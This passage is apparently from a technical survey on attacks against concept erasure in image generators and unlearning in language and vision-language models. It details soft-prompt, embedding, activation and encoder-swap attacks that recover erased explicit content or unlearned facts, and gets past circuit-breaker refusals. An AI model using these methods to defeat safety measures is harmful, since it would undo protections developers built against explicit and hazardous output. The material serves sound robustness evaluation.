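Zhang and colleagues compared the two components directly on erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The recovery rates are for UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches over words.

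| Method | Component edited | Recovery rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.2% | 18.2 |
| Adversarial training without the ordinary prompts | Denoiser | 43.5% | 26.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5% | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.1% | 19.3 |

ESD on the encoder has the lowest recovery rate, but its FID of 59.1 indicates badly damaged images, so it would draw the erased concept badly along with most other things. AdvUnlearn repairs most of that damage and still has a much lower recovery rate than any of the denoiser edits. This is probably because every prompt UnlearnDiffAtk tries has to pass through the encoder. An edited encoder can map many different wordings to harmless embeddings, while editing only the denoiser leaves it to handle every embedding the unedited encoder can produce.

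FID can miss milder damage to an encoder, because an untouched denoiser may still draw good pictures of the wrong thing. The CLIP score, which detects such mismatches, fell from 0.311 to 0.290 with AdvUnlearn on the encoder and to 0.302 with ESD on the denoiser. The drop was smaller for objects and styles, where scores were 0.305 to 0.308. There were still some odd mistakes, such as the model with the tench erased drawing a baby in a pond when given "baby tench in a pond".

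### What continuous embeddings change

Zhang and colleagues also attacked their edited encoders with textual inversion. The learned embedding replaces a word and still passes through the edited encoder, so the attack tests the encoder on a much larger set of possible inputs.

| Erased concept | UnlearnDiffAtk | Textual inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Church | 6% | 36% |
| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 28% |
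| Parachute | 14% | 48% |
| Tench | 4% | 24% |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 44% |

Two other attacks that search over words recovered at most 4% for churches and nothing for Van Gogh's style. The same encoder still turns some token embeddings into his style, even though the erasure looks almost perfect when tested with words alone.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger search space. As in other tests with textual inversion, the photographs may also account for some of the recoveries. The training procedure may matter too. AdvUnlearn searches over continuous embeddings during training but always leaves the concept's name in the prompt, so it never trains against embeddings that replace the name.

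The true rates for textual inversion may be much higher, so the 24% measured here for the tench is a poor guide to what a determined adversary could achieve. In the tests of STEREO, Srivatsan and colleagues recovered the tench from an AdvUnlearn model in 91.0% of pictures. They may have used a stronger search, or their edited encoder may have been weaker.

### Making two sets of prompts indistinguishable

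Text Encoder Alignment (TEA) takes about five seconds to train on an A100 graphics card. Farashah and colleagues pair each prompt that mentions the concept with several "anchor" prompts that describe a similar scene without it. To erase Van Gogh's style, one might pair "a harbour painted by Van Gogh" with "a painting of a harbour". They used 20 prompts for each artist and five anchors for each prompt, all written by a language model.

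The training is a game between the encoder and a small second network, the discriminator. The discriminator $\mathcal D$ looks at one output vector at a time and estimates the probability that it came from a concept prompt. The encoder then changes so that the discriminator takes the concept prompts for anchors. Write $v^c_t$ and $v^a_t$ for the encoder's outputs at position $t$ of a concept prompt and an anchor, and $\hat v^a_t$ for the original encoder's output for the anchor. The encoder minimises

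$$-\lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\operatorname*{mean}_t\,\log\left(1-\mathcal D(v^c_t)\right)+\lambda_{\text{pres}}\,\operatorname*{mean}_t\left(1-\cos(v^a_t,\hat v^a_t)\right).$$

The first term rewards the encoder for fooling the discriminator. The second, the preservation loss, keeps the anchors' vectors pointing in nearly the same directions as before. Without it, the encoder could fool the discriminator by ruining the vectors for both sets of prompts.

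Farashah and colleagues apply the game to every word in the prompt, including the words that name the concept. When they applied it only to the words that name the concept, the recovery rate on one set of adversarial prompts for explicit content rose from 1.2% to 28.3%. The encoder's attention layers copy information about the concept to other positions, as Lu and colleagues showed with the puppy. The game leaves out the padding, although the padding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 also contains a summary of the prompt. The low recovery rates suggest that the edit carries over to the padding in practice, but the loss does not require it to.

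A bound on the concept risk motivates the method. Let $P_c$ be the distribution of concept prompts, $P_a$ that of the anchors, and $M'$ the model with its edited encoder. Then

$$\mathcal R_{P_c}(M')\le\mathcal R_{P_a}(M')+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H},\qquad d_{\mathcal H}=2\sup_{\eta\in\mathcal H}\left|\Pr_{P_c}[\eta(z)=1]-\Pr_{P_a}[\eta(z)=1]\right|,$$

where $\mathcal H$ is a set of yes-or-no tests $\eta$ on embeddings. The proof is short. The concept risk is the average of $h(z)$, the chance that the generator draws the concept from embedding $z$. That average equals the area under the curve $\Pr[h(z)>s]$ as $s$ goes from 0 to 1. At each $s$, "is $h(z)$ above $s$?" is one of the tests in $\mathcal H$, so the two curves are never further apart than $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H}$, and neither are the areas under them. If the best test said "yes" to 12% of the concept prompts and 10% of the anchors,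 concept prompts could draw the concept at most two percentage points more often than anchors do.

The guarantee has three limitations. First, it requires $\mathcal H$ to include tests that predict what the denoiser will draw from a whole embedding, but the actual discriminator is a two-layer network that classifies single vectors. Farashah and colleagues tested the result with a linear classifier and found that concept prompts and anchors became harder to tell apart at every layer, but this does not show that no test can separate them. Second, the bound applies to an average over $P_c$, so an unusual prompt could still far exceed it. Third, it covers only embeddings produced by the edited encoder, so it gives no limit for an embedding that someone feeds directly to the denoiser.

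TEA does very well against adversarial prompts that other tools had prepared. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it cut the recovery rate from 92.6% to 1.1%, averaged over three sets of prompts for explicit content. AdvUnlearn reached 1.4% in the same test, but with a lower CLIP score (29.2, compared with 30.7 for TEA and 31.5 for the unedited model). On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer model with a transformer denoiser and three text encoders, TEA cut the rate from 42.8% to 7.5%. The next best method, DES, which also edits the text encoders, cut it to 24.9%.

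The evidence on art styles is weaker. Farashah and colleagues used LPIPS, a perceptual distance, to measure how much the edited model's pictures differed from the original model's. After Van Gogh was erased from version 1.4, the distance was 0.40 for prompts that named Van Gogh and 0.18 for prompts that named other artists. For AdvUnlearn, the distances were 0.40 and 0.22. So the edit mostly affects the prompts it targets, but a large distance only shows that the picture changed, and the new picture could still be in Van Gogh's style.

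### Editing the first block to change the last

HiRM, the method of Lee and colleagues, combines the causal-tracing result with another observation about text encoders, that early layers hold loose collections of features and only the last layers assemble them into a coherent meaning. HiRM changes the weights of the first block only, but its loss applies to the output of the last:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert v_t^{(L)}-k\,\hat r_t\right\rVert^2 .$$

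Here $v_t^{(L)}$ is the last block's output at position $t$ for a prompt that names the concept, $\hat r_t$ is a target direction, and $k$ sets the target's length. One version, HiRM-R, uses random directions. The other, HiRM-S, uses the original encoder's output for a related concept, so that "Van Gogh" might become "painting".

An experiment by Lee and colleagues supports applying the loss to the last layer's output. When they applied it to an early layer's output, explicit content appeared for as few as 0.3% of a set of risky prompts, down from 24.8%, but the CLIP score fell from 31.0 to 18.7, so the pictures had little to do with their prompts. When they applied it to the last layer's output, explicit content appeared for 2.5% of the prompts and the CLIP score was 30.1.

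On a benchmark of 20 object classes and 51 painting styles, HiRM-S kept a classifier from recognising the erased object in 96.2% of pictures, while the classifier still recognised the other objects 97.8% of the time. For styles, the figures were 96.2% and 92.7%.

HiRM also transfers to Flux. Lee and colleagues replaced Flux's CLIP encoder with one they had already edited, and the recovery rate for explicit content with Ring-A-Bell's prompts fell from about 88% to between 38% and 44%. That is a large effect for an encoder that, according to Jiang and colleagues, supplies only a coarse summary of the prompt. Flux's other encoder, T5, was unedited and could still pass the concept on. Farashah and colleagues replaced both encoders with ones from their edited Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the rate on Flux, averaged over their three sets of prompts, fell from 66.2% to 24.5%. Some of the remaining detections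 were errors, since the detector flagged pictures of clothed people. On one set of prompts, the detector classified 12.2% of the pictures as explicit, while a vision-language model classified only 0.3% that way.

### Where the attacks enter

All three teams report tests against an adversary with access to the weights. The table shows where these attacks enter the model.

| Method | Attack | Erased content | Point of entry | Recovery rate |
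|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | UnlearnDiffAtk | Explicit content | Words | 21.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | Textual inversion | Church | Token embeddings | 36% |
| TEA | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ten public figures | Words | 4% |
| HiRM-S | UnlearnDiffAtk | Explicit content | Words | 19.0% |
| HiRM-S | Finishing the original model's picture | Objects | Latent | 9.4% |
| HiRM-S | Extra noise during generation | Objects | Latent | 7.0% |

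None of these attacks bypasses the text encoder by feeding an embedding directly to the denoiser. "White-box" here means that the adversary can use the weights to improve a prompt, but the prompt still goes through the edited encoder. TEA's 4% comes from only 50 pictures, so its lead over AdvUnlearn's 6% in the same test is a single picture.

Lee and colleagues' two latent probes only partly bypass the encoder. In the first, the edited model finishes a picture that the original model began. HiRM leaves the denoiser unchanged, so anyone who supplied the original text embedding for the remaining steps would get exactly the picture that the original model draws. The low rate of 9.4% must therefore come from the edited encoder's output, which steers the half-drawn object towards something else.

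The papers say little about adversaries who change the weights. Farashah and colleagues leave to future work whether the erasure resists relearning, in which someone fine-tunes the edited model on a few examples of the concept. Zhang and colleagues list only the amount of computation required as a limitation. Lee and colleagues do not discuss relearning.

### Putting the original encoder back

An adversary can replace the edited encoder $\tau'$ with the original $\tau$, which turns the edited model $G\circ\tau'$ back into the original $G\circ\tau$ and reproduces its images exactly for a given starting latent. For Stable Diffusion, $\tau$ is a CLIP model that OpenAI published. The swap requires no photographs, optimisation or knowledge of which concept the developer erased, and it undoes every erasure in the encoder at once.

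This restoration is deduced from the fact that the generator is frozen. None of these methods' developers tested it as an attack, but they did measure the configurations before and after it.

The clearest pair comes from *CLIPErase* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024), which erases a concept from CLIP by pushing the embeddings of its pictures away from those of their captions. Two further losses keep other pictures matched to their captions and the model's outputs close to the original's. The method edits both of CLIP's encoders, but Stable Diffusion uses only the text encoder. Yang and colleagues generated pictures from 50 captions per object, once with the standard text encoder and once with the edited one, and ran an object detector on the results. One caption described a woman holding an apple next to a display of oranges, apples and melons.

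Zhang and colleagues' reuse experiment provides three more pairs. They installed the encoder they had trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in other generators, then ran UnlearnDiffAtk against each generator with its own encoder and with the edited one.

| Generator | Edited encoder | Content | Original encoder | Edited encoder in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | CLIPErase | Apple | 100% | 2% |
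| Stable Diffusion | CLIPErase | Bicycle | 90% | 8% |
| Stable Diffusion | CLIPErase | Chair | 84% | 6% |
| Stable Diffusion | CLIPErase | Elephant | 88% | 6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | AdvUnlearn | Explicit content | 95.7% | 16.2% |
| DreamShaper | AdvUnlearn | Explicit content | 90.1% | 61.3% |
| Protogen | AdvUnlearn | Explicit content | 83.1% | 43.0% |

Yang and colleagues present the drop from 100% to 2% as a successful erasure. Someone who holds the edited model could reverse that drop by swapping the original encoder back in, because the denoiser was the same in both cases and could draw an apple whenever it received the right embedding.

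This is also better evidence than textual inversion that the generator kept the concept. With textual inversion, some of the concept's appearance may have come from the photographs. Here the adversary adds only the standard encoder, which turns the word "apple" into numbers and cannot generate images.

The results for DreamShaper and Protogen, two community models, show that a reused encoder gives weaker protection as the new generator differs more from the original. Zhang and colleagues trained their encoder against Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoiser, so it learned to avoid embeddings that lead that denoiser to generate explicit content. Other denoisers generate such content from somewhat different embeddings, which would explain the weaker protection.

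This deduction holds only if the adversary has the encoder that the generator was trained with and the generator itself is unchanged. If a developer trained a private encoder and released only the edited version, the adversary couldn't simply swap the original back in, but could still search for embeddings that produce the concept. If the developer also erased the concept from the denoiser, restoring the original encoder would reverse only the encoder edit.

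If someone puts the original text encoder back into an open-weight model, only the denoiser edit remains. Lee and colleagues' experiments on Flux give an idea of how much protection that edit provides. With one set of Ring-A-Bell's prompts, the recovery rate for explicit content was 88.4% for the unedited model, 41.1% after ESD on the denoiser, and 12.6% after they added HiRM's encoder, so the swap would return the rate to 41.1%. With EraseAnything on the denoiser, adding HiRM lowered the rate from 29.5% to 3.2%, and the swap would raise it to 29.5% again.

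### An edited encoder on someone else's server

For a hosted service that accepts only text, the edited encoder is a real barrier, because customers can't replace it and every prompt they type has to go through it. Lee and colleagues intend their method for deployments that a provider or platform controls. The relevant tests for that setting use adversarial prompts written without access to the model, and the results are good. Average recovery was 1.1% for TEA, and recovery for HiRM-S was at most 3.3% on any of four sets of such prompts.

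Even these rates may be optimistic, because the prompts came from fixed collections that nobody had adapted to the edited encoder by looking at the resulting pictures. Receler also seemed robust to Ring-A-Bell's prompts until Komaei Koma and colleagues repeatedly reworded their own prompts in response to the pictures it produced. TEA and HiRM would need the same kind of test before a provider could rely on their low rates.

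The barrier also depends on the service accepting only text. Customers who can upload their own token embeddings can try the method Zhang and colleagues used to recover churches for 36% of prompts, although they would have to learn the embedding without the edited weights. An image-editing feature is probably worse. Weng and colleagues found that inverting a photograph and regenerating it with an empty prompt usually worked even on the edited denoisers they tested. A service that edited only its text encoder would still run the original denoiser, and an empty prompt gives the encoder no concept to redirect.

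## Soft prompts against unlearned language models

Anyone with a language model's weights can feed it embeddings that match no word in the vocabulary. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Leo Schwinn and colleagues used this to recover facts that language models had supposedly unlearned. Their attack works much like textual inversion, except that the optimisation uses no examples of the forgotten material.

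### A fixed question and a few extra vectors

The adversary appends a soft prompt, a short sequence of freely adjustable vectors, to a question such as "Who are Harry's two best friends?". An optimiser changes these vectors, but not the question or the model's weights, until the model is likely to begin its answer with a chosen opening.

Let $e_i$ be the embeddings of question $i$, $s$ the soft prompt and $y_i$ the opening. The individual version of the attack learns a separate soft prompt for each question:

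$$s_i=\arg\min_{s}\;\mathcal L\big(F(e_i\,\Vert\,s),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $F$ is the model, $\Vert$ means "followed by", and $\mathcal L$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model finds the opening likely. The universal version learns one soft prompt for all $N$ questions:

$$s_*=\arg\min_{s}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L\big(F(e_i\,\Vert\,s),\,y_i\big).$$

At each step, the optimiser moves every number in the soft prompt by the same small amount, in whichever direction lowers the loss. Each vector has 4,096 numbers in Llama 2 7B, the model used for all the unlearning tests in that paper. Schwinn and colleagues put no limit on how far the vectors can move.

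The opening never contains the answer. For one set of questions, it was always "Sure, the answer is". For the Harry Potter questions, GPT-4 wrote openings such as "Certainly, Harry's two best friends are", and the researchers checked by hand that none contained the answer. The optimiser therefore pushes the model towards answering confidently, but not towards any particular answer. If the model then writes "Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger", it must have got the names from its weights or guessed them.

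A variant of the attack also decodes the intermediate layers. A language model normally converts only its last layer's output into the next token. The multi-layer attack applies the same conversion to every earlier layer, which gives one candidate token per layer. The last layer's token is added to the running text and the procedure repeats, so each layer produces its own version of the answer. This could reveal a fact that a middle layer retrieves and a later layer suppresses, but the last layer gave correct answers most often, and the first 16 of the model's 32 layers gave none.

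### What the models had unlearned

Who Is Harry Potter is an unlearning method by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich (2023), who published a version of Llama 2 7B trained with it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as creating a generic version of the text to forget and fine-tuning the model on it. The model learns to continue a passage from the Harry Potter books as if it came from some other story.

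TOFU is a benchmark about fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on question-answer pairs about the authors, then have it unlearn some of the pairs, called the forget set. Because the authors don't exist, a model fine-tuned without the forget set is a proper reference model, which is almost impossible to obtain for Harry Potter. The smallest forget set has 40 questions, 1% of the total.

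Schwinn and colleagues attacked TOFU models unlearned with either gradient ascent on the forget set or gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on the rest of the data to limit the damage.

### Recovering Harry Potter

Schwinn and colleagues tested the Harry Potter model with 55 short-answer questions and searched the responses for keywords. The original Llama 2 answered 19 correctly (34.5%), and the unlearned model answered two (3.6%). When asked for the name of Harry's godfather, the unlearned model began describing *The Cuckoo's Calling* by Robert Galbraith, a pen name of J.K. Rowling, but with a soft prompt it named Sirius Black.

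The table gives the share of questions that each version of the attack recovered.

| Soft prompt | Layers read | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Last | 20.0% | 16.4% | 14.5% |
| Individual | All | 25.5% | 21.8% | 20.0% |
| Universal | Last | 25.5% | 25.5% | 16.4% |
| Universal | All | 30.9% | 30.9% | 25.5% |

The best result, 30.9%, is only two questions short of the original model's score. Longer soft prompts did worse, and a soft prompt shared by all the questions did better than one fitted to each. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The loss depends only on the opening, and with 20 vectors and a single question, an optimiser can force that opening in many ways that don't help the answer or even disrupt it. If the soft prompts had been supplying the answers, longer ones should have done better, since more vectors can carry more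 information.

### A hundred attempts per question

Those recovery rates count a question as recovered if any of many attempts succeeds. The optimiser runs for 100 steps, and the model answers the question after each one. The measure, cumulative success, is

$$\mathrm{CU}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of questions, and $\delta_i$ is 1 if at least one response to question $i$ contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Schwinn and colleagues argue that a model which has unlearned sensitive information shouldn't reveal it on any attempt. That is a sensible standard for privacy, but it makes the comparison with the original model unfair, because the original's 34.5% comes from a single attempt per question.

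Repeated sampling recovered a lot of the unlearned information even without a soft prompt. When the researchers sampled 100 random answers to each question from the unlearned model at the best temperature, cumulative success was 27.8%. Combining this sampling with the embedding attacks raised it to 38.2%, higher than the original model's score. This doesn't show that the attacked model contains more knowledge than the original, which might also have scored higher with so many attempts.

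The averages per attempt are better evidence that the soft prompts have an effect. An attempt succeeded 3.6% of the time with random sampling and 9.7% of the time with a soft prompt that had triggered the opening. The chance of success also varied widely between questions. If every question had a 3.6% chance on each of 100 independent attempts, random sampling would recover 97% of them. It recovered 27.8%, so the model must have had almost no chance on most questions and a fairly good chance on a minority.

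Measuring cumulative success also requires knowing the answer. A researcher can search 100 responses for "Fluffy", but an adversary who wants to learn the name of the three-headed dog has to decide which response to believe. In one response under attack, the model gave several emoji as the dog's name before "Fluffy".

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, generalise the measure to any number of attempts $k$ and any score $S$ between 0 and 1:

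$$\mathrm{leak@}k=\mathbb E\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k}S_j\Big].$$

If answers are simply right or wrong, and $c$ out of $n$ sampled answers to a question are right, they estimate this as

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

the chance that a random batch of $k$ samples contains a right answer. A question that the model answers correctly in two out of 200 samples scores 1% for one attempt and 75% for 100 attempts.

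They applied it to TOFU using a Llama 3.2 model with about a billion parameters, and a second model judged whether each response implied the correct answer. They used ordinary questions and random sampling, with no soft prompts. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a newer unlearning method that treats the forget-set answers as responses the model should avoid, and BLUR-NPO is a variant of it.

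| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |

The retrained model never saw the forgotten authors, but 128 attempts still "recovered" 62.2% of the answers, so it must have guessed them. In a similar test on news articles, one question asked for the new number of bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. A model retrained without the article gave the right number, 669, at least once in 64 attempts.

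The 74.5% recovery rate for NPO therefore overstates how much knowledge remained, since only the 12 points above the retrained model suggest that any did. BLUR-NPO leaks less than the retrained model. Schwinn and colleagues had no retrained model for Harry Potter, so nobody knows how much of their 30.9% a model without the books could guess. It could probably guess little, since names like Hogsmeade are much harder to guess than a number close to 666.

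Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a defence, RULE, which samples the model's answers during unlearning and adds any leaks to the forget set. This cut the rate at 128 attempts to 4.1%. That is far below the retrained model's rate, so RULE must also stop the model from making lucky guesses.

### Questions the optimiser never saw

A universal soft prompt can be trained on some questions and tested on others. In the best test of this kind, Schwinn and colleagues trained a single vector on a quarter of the Harry Potter questions. It recovered the answers to 28.6% of the rest, nearly as high a share as when they trained and tested on the same questions. The vector seems to work as a general instruction to answer questions about the books.

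When they trained on half the questions, the best result was only 17.9%. They conclude that training on fewer questions helps, but that result is 5 of 28 questions and the one they compare it with is 12 of 42, which is too few to tell whether it does.

On TOFU, they measured success with ROUGE-1, the word overlap between a response and the correct answer. The overlap was 0.28 after gradient ascent and 0.26 after gradient difference. Soft prompts raised it to between 0.49 and 0.54, and to as much as 0.52 on unseen questions. (The paper defines its cumulative version as the lowest overlap across attempts, presumably a slip for the highest.)

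These gains are less impressive than they look. Reisizadeh and colleagues point out that TOFU's answers are full sentences, with the sensitive fact in only a small part of each. One question asks for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a particular date. The retrained model repeated the place and date but gave a wrong name, and its answer still matched ten of the thirteen words in the correct one. That overlap, about 0.77, is well above anything the soft prompts achieved. The attack clearly gets the unlearned models to write relevant sentences again, but the overlap doesn't measure how many of the facts are right.

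In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found soft prompts much less effective. They edited three language models to give false answers to questions such as which sport an athlete plays, and compared the effects of editing different parts of the model. For each edited model, they trained soft prompts to bring back the true answers for half of the edited facts and tested the prompts on the other half. The soft prompts recovered little, except on Gemma 2 9B, where they had some success against certain edits to facts about athletes.

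The edits may not have removed the facts, though. Guo and colleagues tried soft prompts because many of the edited models had already revealed facts after simpler changes, such as turning the question into multiple choice. A different wording could therefore recover facts that a trained soft prompt missed. The training sets were also small, since some edits covered only 16 facts. And the edited models had learned a specific false answer to each question, so a prompt that made them more confident could make them repeat that answer.

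### Newer methods under attack

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets a model's activations at a chosen layer rather than its answers. It trains the model to map activations for text on the forgotten subject to a random vector, while leaving activations for other text unchanged. Later layers then receive little usable information about the forgotten subject.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, attacked RMU and seven other methods. They trained 64 versions of Llama 3 8B to unlearn hazardous biology and added one that other researchers had released. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing scores 25%. Their embedding attack made a change of limited size to the embeddings of an introductory sentence that came before every question. They trained this change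 on 64 questions. Because the same change has to work for every question, it can't contain the answers to new ones. A related attack changed the activations at the fifth layer.

Each of the two attacks took only 600 forward and 600 backward passes through the model, while a standard gradient-guided search over words took at least 5,120 forward passes. Models vulnerable to the embedding attack also tended to be vulnerable to text attacks, so a developer could use the embedding attack as a quick check before releasing a model that accepts only text.

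| Method | No attack | Best attack using words | Best attack on embeddings, activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The last column includes fine-tuning, which was especially effective, so its figures are only an upper limit on what the embedding attack recovered. Tamper Attack Resistance held up best, but its models often failed to produce fluent text.

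RMU may also look stronger than it is because it interferes with the attacker's search. *Soft Prompt Threats* and similar attacks use gradients to guide that search, and *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) argues that under RMU these gradients provide little useful information.

An attack on RMU's activations suggests that much of the knowledge remains after unlearning. For *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues removed certain directions from the activations passed between layers. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), this raised accuracy on the biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning, without changing the weights. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports the same pattern. An RMU model scored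 28.0% without an attack, 27.4% under a strengthened search over words and 61.2% under the activation attack. The activation attack needs more than embedding access, because the adversary has to intervene inside the model as it runs.

Representation rerouting, which had the best overall unlearning score in Che and colleagues' work, is also used under the name "circuit breakers" to train models to refuse harmful requests. Its developers reported that embedding attacks got past the refusals only 15.7% of the time for one model and 9.6% for another. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) raised both figures to 100% with three simple changes to the attack, including a different optimiser and several generated answers per request. Getting a model to drop a refusal is easier than getting it to recall an unlearned fact, so unlearned models may resist these attacks better.

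High recovery rates also need careful interpretation. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) recovered TOFU answers after all seven unlearning methods they tried, including three versions of NPO, using about three added vectors on average. But they trained the soft prompts to produce those exact answers, and soft prompts trained this way can force a model to output arbitrary text.

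*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measures how much identifiable information about the forgotten data remains in a model's internal representations. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, this amount correlated strongly with how often attacks succeeded. A developer could use the measure to flag a poor unlearning run without first finding a good attack.

### Training against perturbed activations

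Latent adversarial training builds an attack on the activations into the unlearning itself. Sheshadri and colleagues split the model into its earlier layers $f_\theta$, which turn a prompt $x_i$ into activations, and its later layers $g_\theta$, which turn the activations into a response. They then solve

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),\qquad \delta_i=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\big).$$

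The inner problem finds a small change $\delta_i$ to the activations that pushes the model towards the unwanted response $\tilde y_i$, such as the original text of a Harry Potter book. The outer problem trains the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives the wanted response $y_i$ anyway. AdvUnlearn has the same structure, but it perturbs the prompt instead of the model's layers. The researchers often perturbed several layers at once. For RMU, they perturbed the activations just before the layer that RMU retrains.

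They added latent adversarial training to three unlearning methods. For Harry Potter, they first strengthened Eldan and Russinovich's method by also training the model to do badly on the original text. When they gave the model summaries of the books, its score for familiarity with them was 0.116 without latent adversarial training and 0.039 with it, compared with 0.575 for the original Llama 2. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 45.6% to 43.9%. On the hazardous biology questions, a version of gradient ascent reduced another model's accuracy from 62.5% to 37.4%, and adding latent adversarial training reduced it to 26.9%, close to guessing. Latent adversarial training also made the knowledge somewhat harder to restore by fine-tuning.

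These tests used fine-tuning and various prompts, including Spanish translations and excerpts from the books, but no soft prompts. The training should give some protection against them. A soft prompt changes the activations at the other input positions through the attention layers, and the model was trained to resist such changes. But the training covered only changes up to size $\varepsilon$, and an adversary with the weights can make the vectors in a soft prompt as large as they like.

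Che and colleagues included RMU with latent adversarial training among their eight methods, and it did no better than plain RMU. The best attack using words raised its accuracy by 7 points, compared with 8 for plain RMU, and the best attack of any other kind raised it by 32 points, compared with 31. It had also unlearned less before the attacks, scoring 32% compared with 26% for plain RMU. Sheshadri and colleagues themselves say that the technique is hard to tune, so a different choice of layers or perturbation size might have done better.

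*Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) tests a related defence that also perturbs activations during training. It reports that a search over words regained nearly twice as much from models unlearned without the perturbations as from models unlearned with them. The random-perturbation paper adds random noise where these methods search for the worst change. With a variant of RMU, the noise lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 41.3% to 34.2% under the word search and from 61.4% to 55.9% under the activation attack. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) trains the model to keep its unlearning under small changes to either the activations or the weights.

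Recent tests of new methods have mostly gone back to text-based attacks. *BLADE* (2026) tests its method on TOFU with four types of attack on a model behind an API, including paraphrased questions and optimised suffixes. *What Should Remain After Forgetting* (2026) compares seven methods using prompts that first give the model true facts about the forgotten author. A single exchange of this kind completely undid the unlearning from SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO.

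## Vision-language models: unlearning in one modality

People can ask a vision-language model about the same fact by typing "When did Tokyo Tower open?" or by uploading a photograph of the tower and asking when it opened. Developers often train a model to unlearn a fact using only one of these kinds of question, and the effect may not carry over to the other. Text-only training carries over to images quite well when it teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but often doesn't when it is meant to remove facts about particular people and places.

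### From pixels to the language model

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, write the path of an image through the model as

$$e_I=\mathcal V_\theta(x_I),\qquad e_{IT}=\mathcal P_\psi(e_I),\qquad y=\mathcal L_\sigma(e_T,e_{IT}).$$

Here $x_I$ is the image, $e_T$ the embeddings of the typed text, and $y$ the answer. $\mathcal V$ is the image encoder, $\mathcal L$ the language model, and $\mathcal P$ the projector, which converts image features into vectors the language model can take as input. The original LLaVA used a single matrix as its projector. LLaVA-1.5, which most of the experiments below use, has a two-layer network.

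Each typed token selects one row of the embedding table, so typed prompts can produce only a finite, though huge, set of inputs. The projector's outputs vary continuously with the pixels and need not match any row of the table. An image can therefore put the language model into internal states that no typed prompt produces. Images give less control than soft prompts because every vector has to come from the encoder and projector, but anyone with the weights can skip both and set the vectors directly.

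Most unlearning methods change the language model. Chakraborty and colleagues, for example, freeze the encoder and projector and train LoRA adapters, small matrices added to the language model's existing weights. *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead starts by training the image encoder on deliberately wrong captions, such as a caption about a rabbit for a picture of a dog. If that were the only edit, typed questions about dogs would get the same answers as before, because text never passes through the image encoder. An adversary could also restore the original image encoder, as with an edited text encoder.

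An edit to the language model can affect both routes, since every answer comes out of it, but it may not affect them equally. If the model stores Tokyo Tower's opening date once, and both the name and the photograph lead to it, removing the date would cover both. But the edit might only break the link between the words "Tokyo Tower" and the date, while the photograph still leads there. The model can also stop recognising the tower in pictures but still answer typed questions about it. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this association removal, as opposed to removal of the whole concept.

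### Refusals learned from text

Chakraborty and colleagues trained two versions of LLaVA on text alone. The training made harmful answers less likely and refusals more likely, and it penalized changes to the answers to ordinary questions. They then tested the models on two collections of image attacks. Jailbreak in Pieces pairs perturbed images with harmless-looking text, and JailBreakV draws on eight sources. The table gives the share of answers that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged harmful.

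| Model | Test | Original | Unlearned on text | Unlearned on images with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Typed requests | 16.2% | 6.0% | 11.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Jailbreak in Pieces | 75.7% | 7.5% | 28.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | JailBreakV | 37.5% | 1.8% | 21.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Typed requests | 12.2% | 5.9% | 10.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Jailbreak in Pieces | 54.9% | 2.1% | 26.8% |
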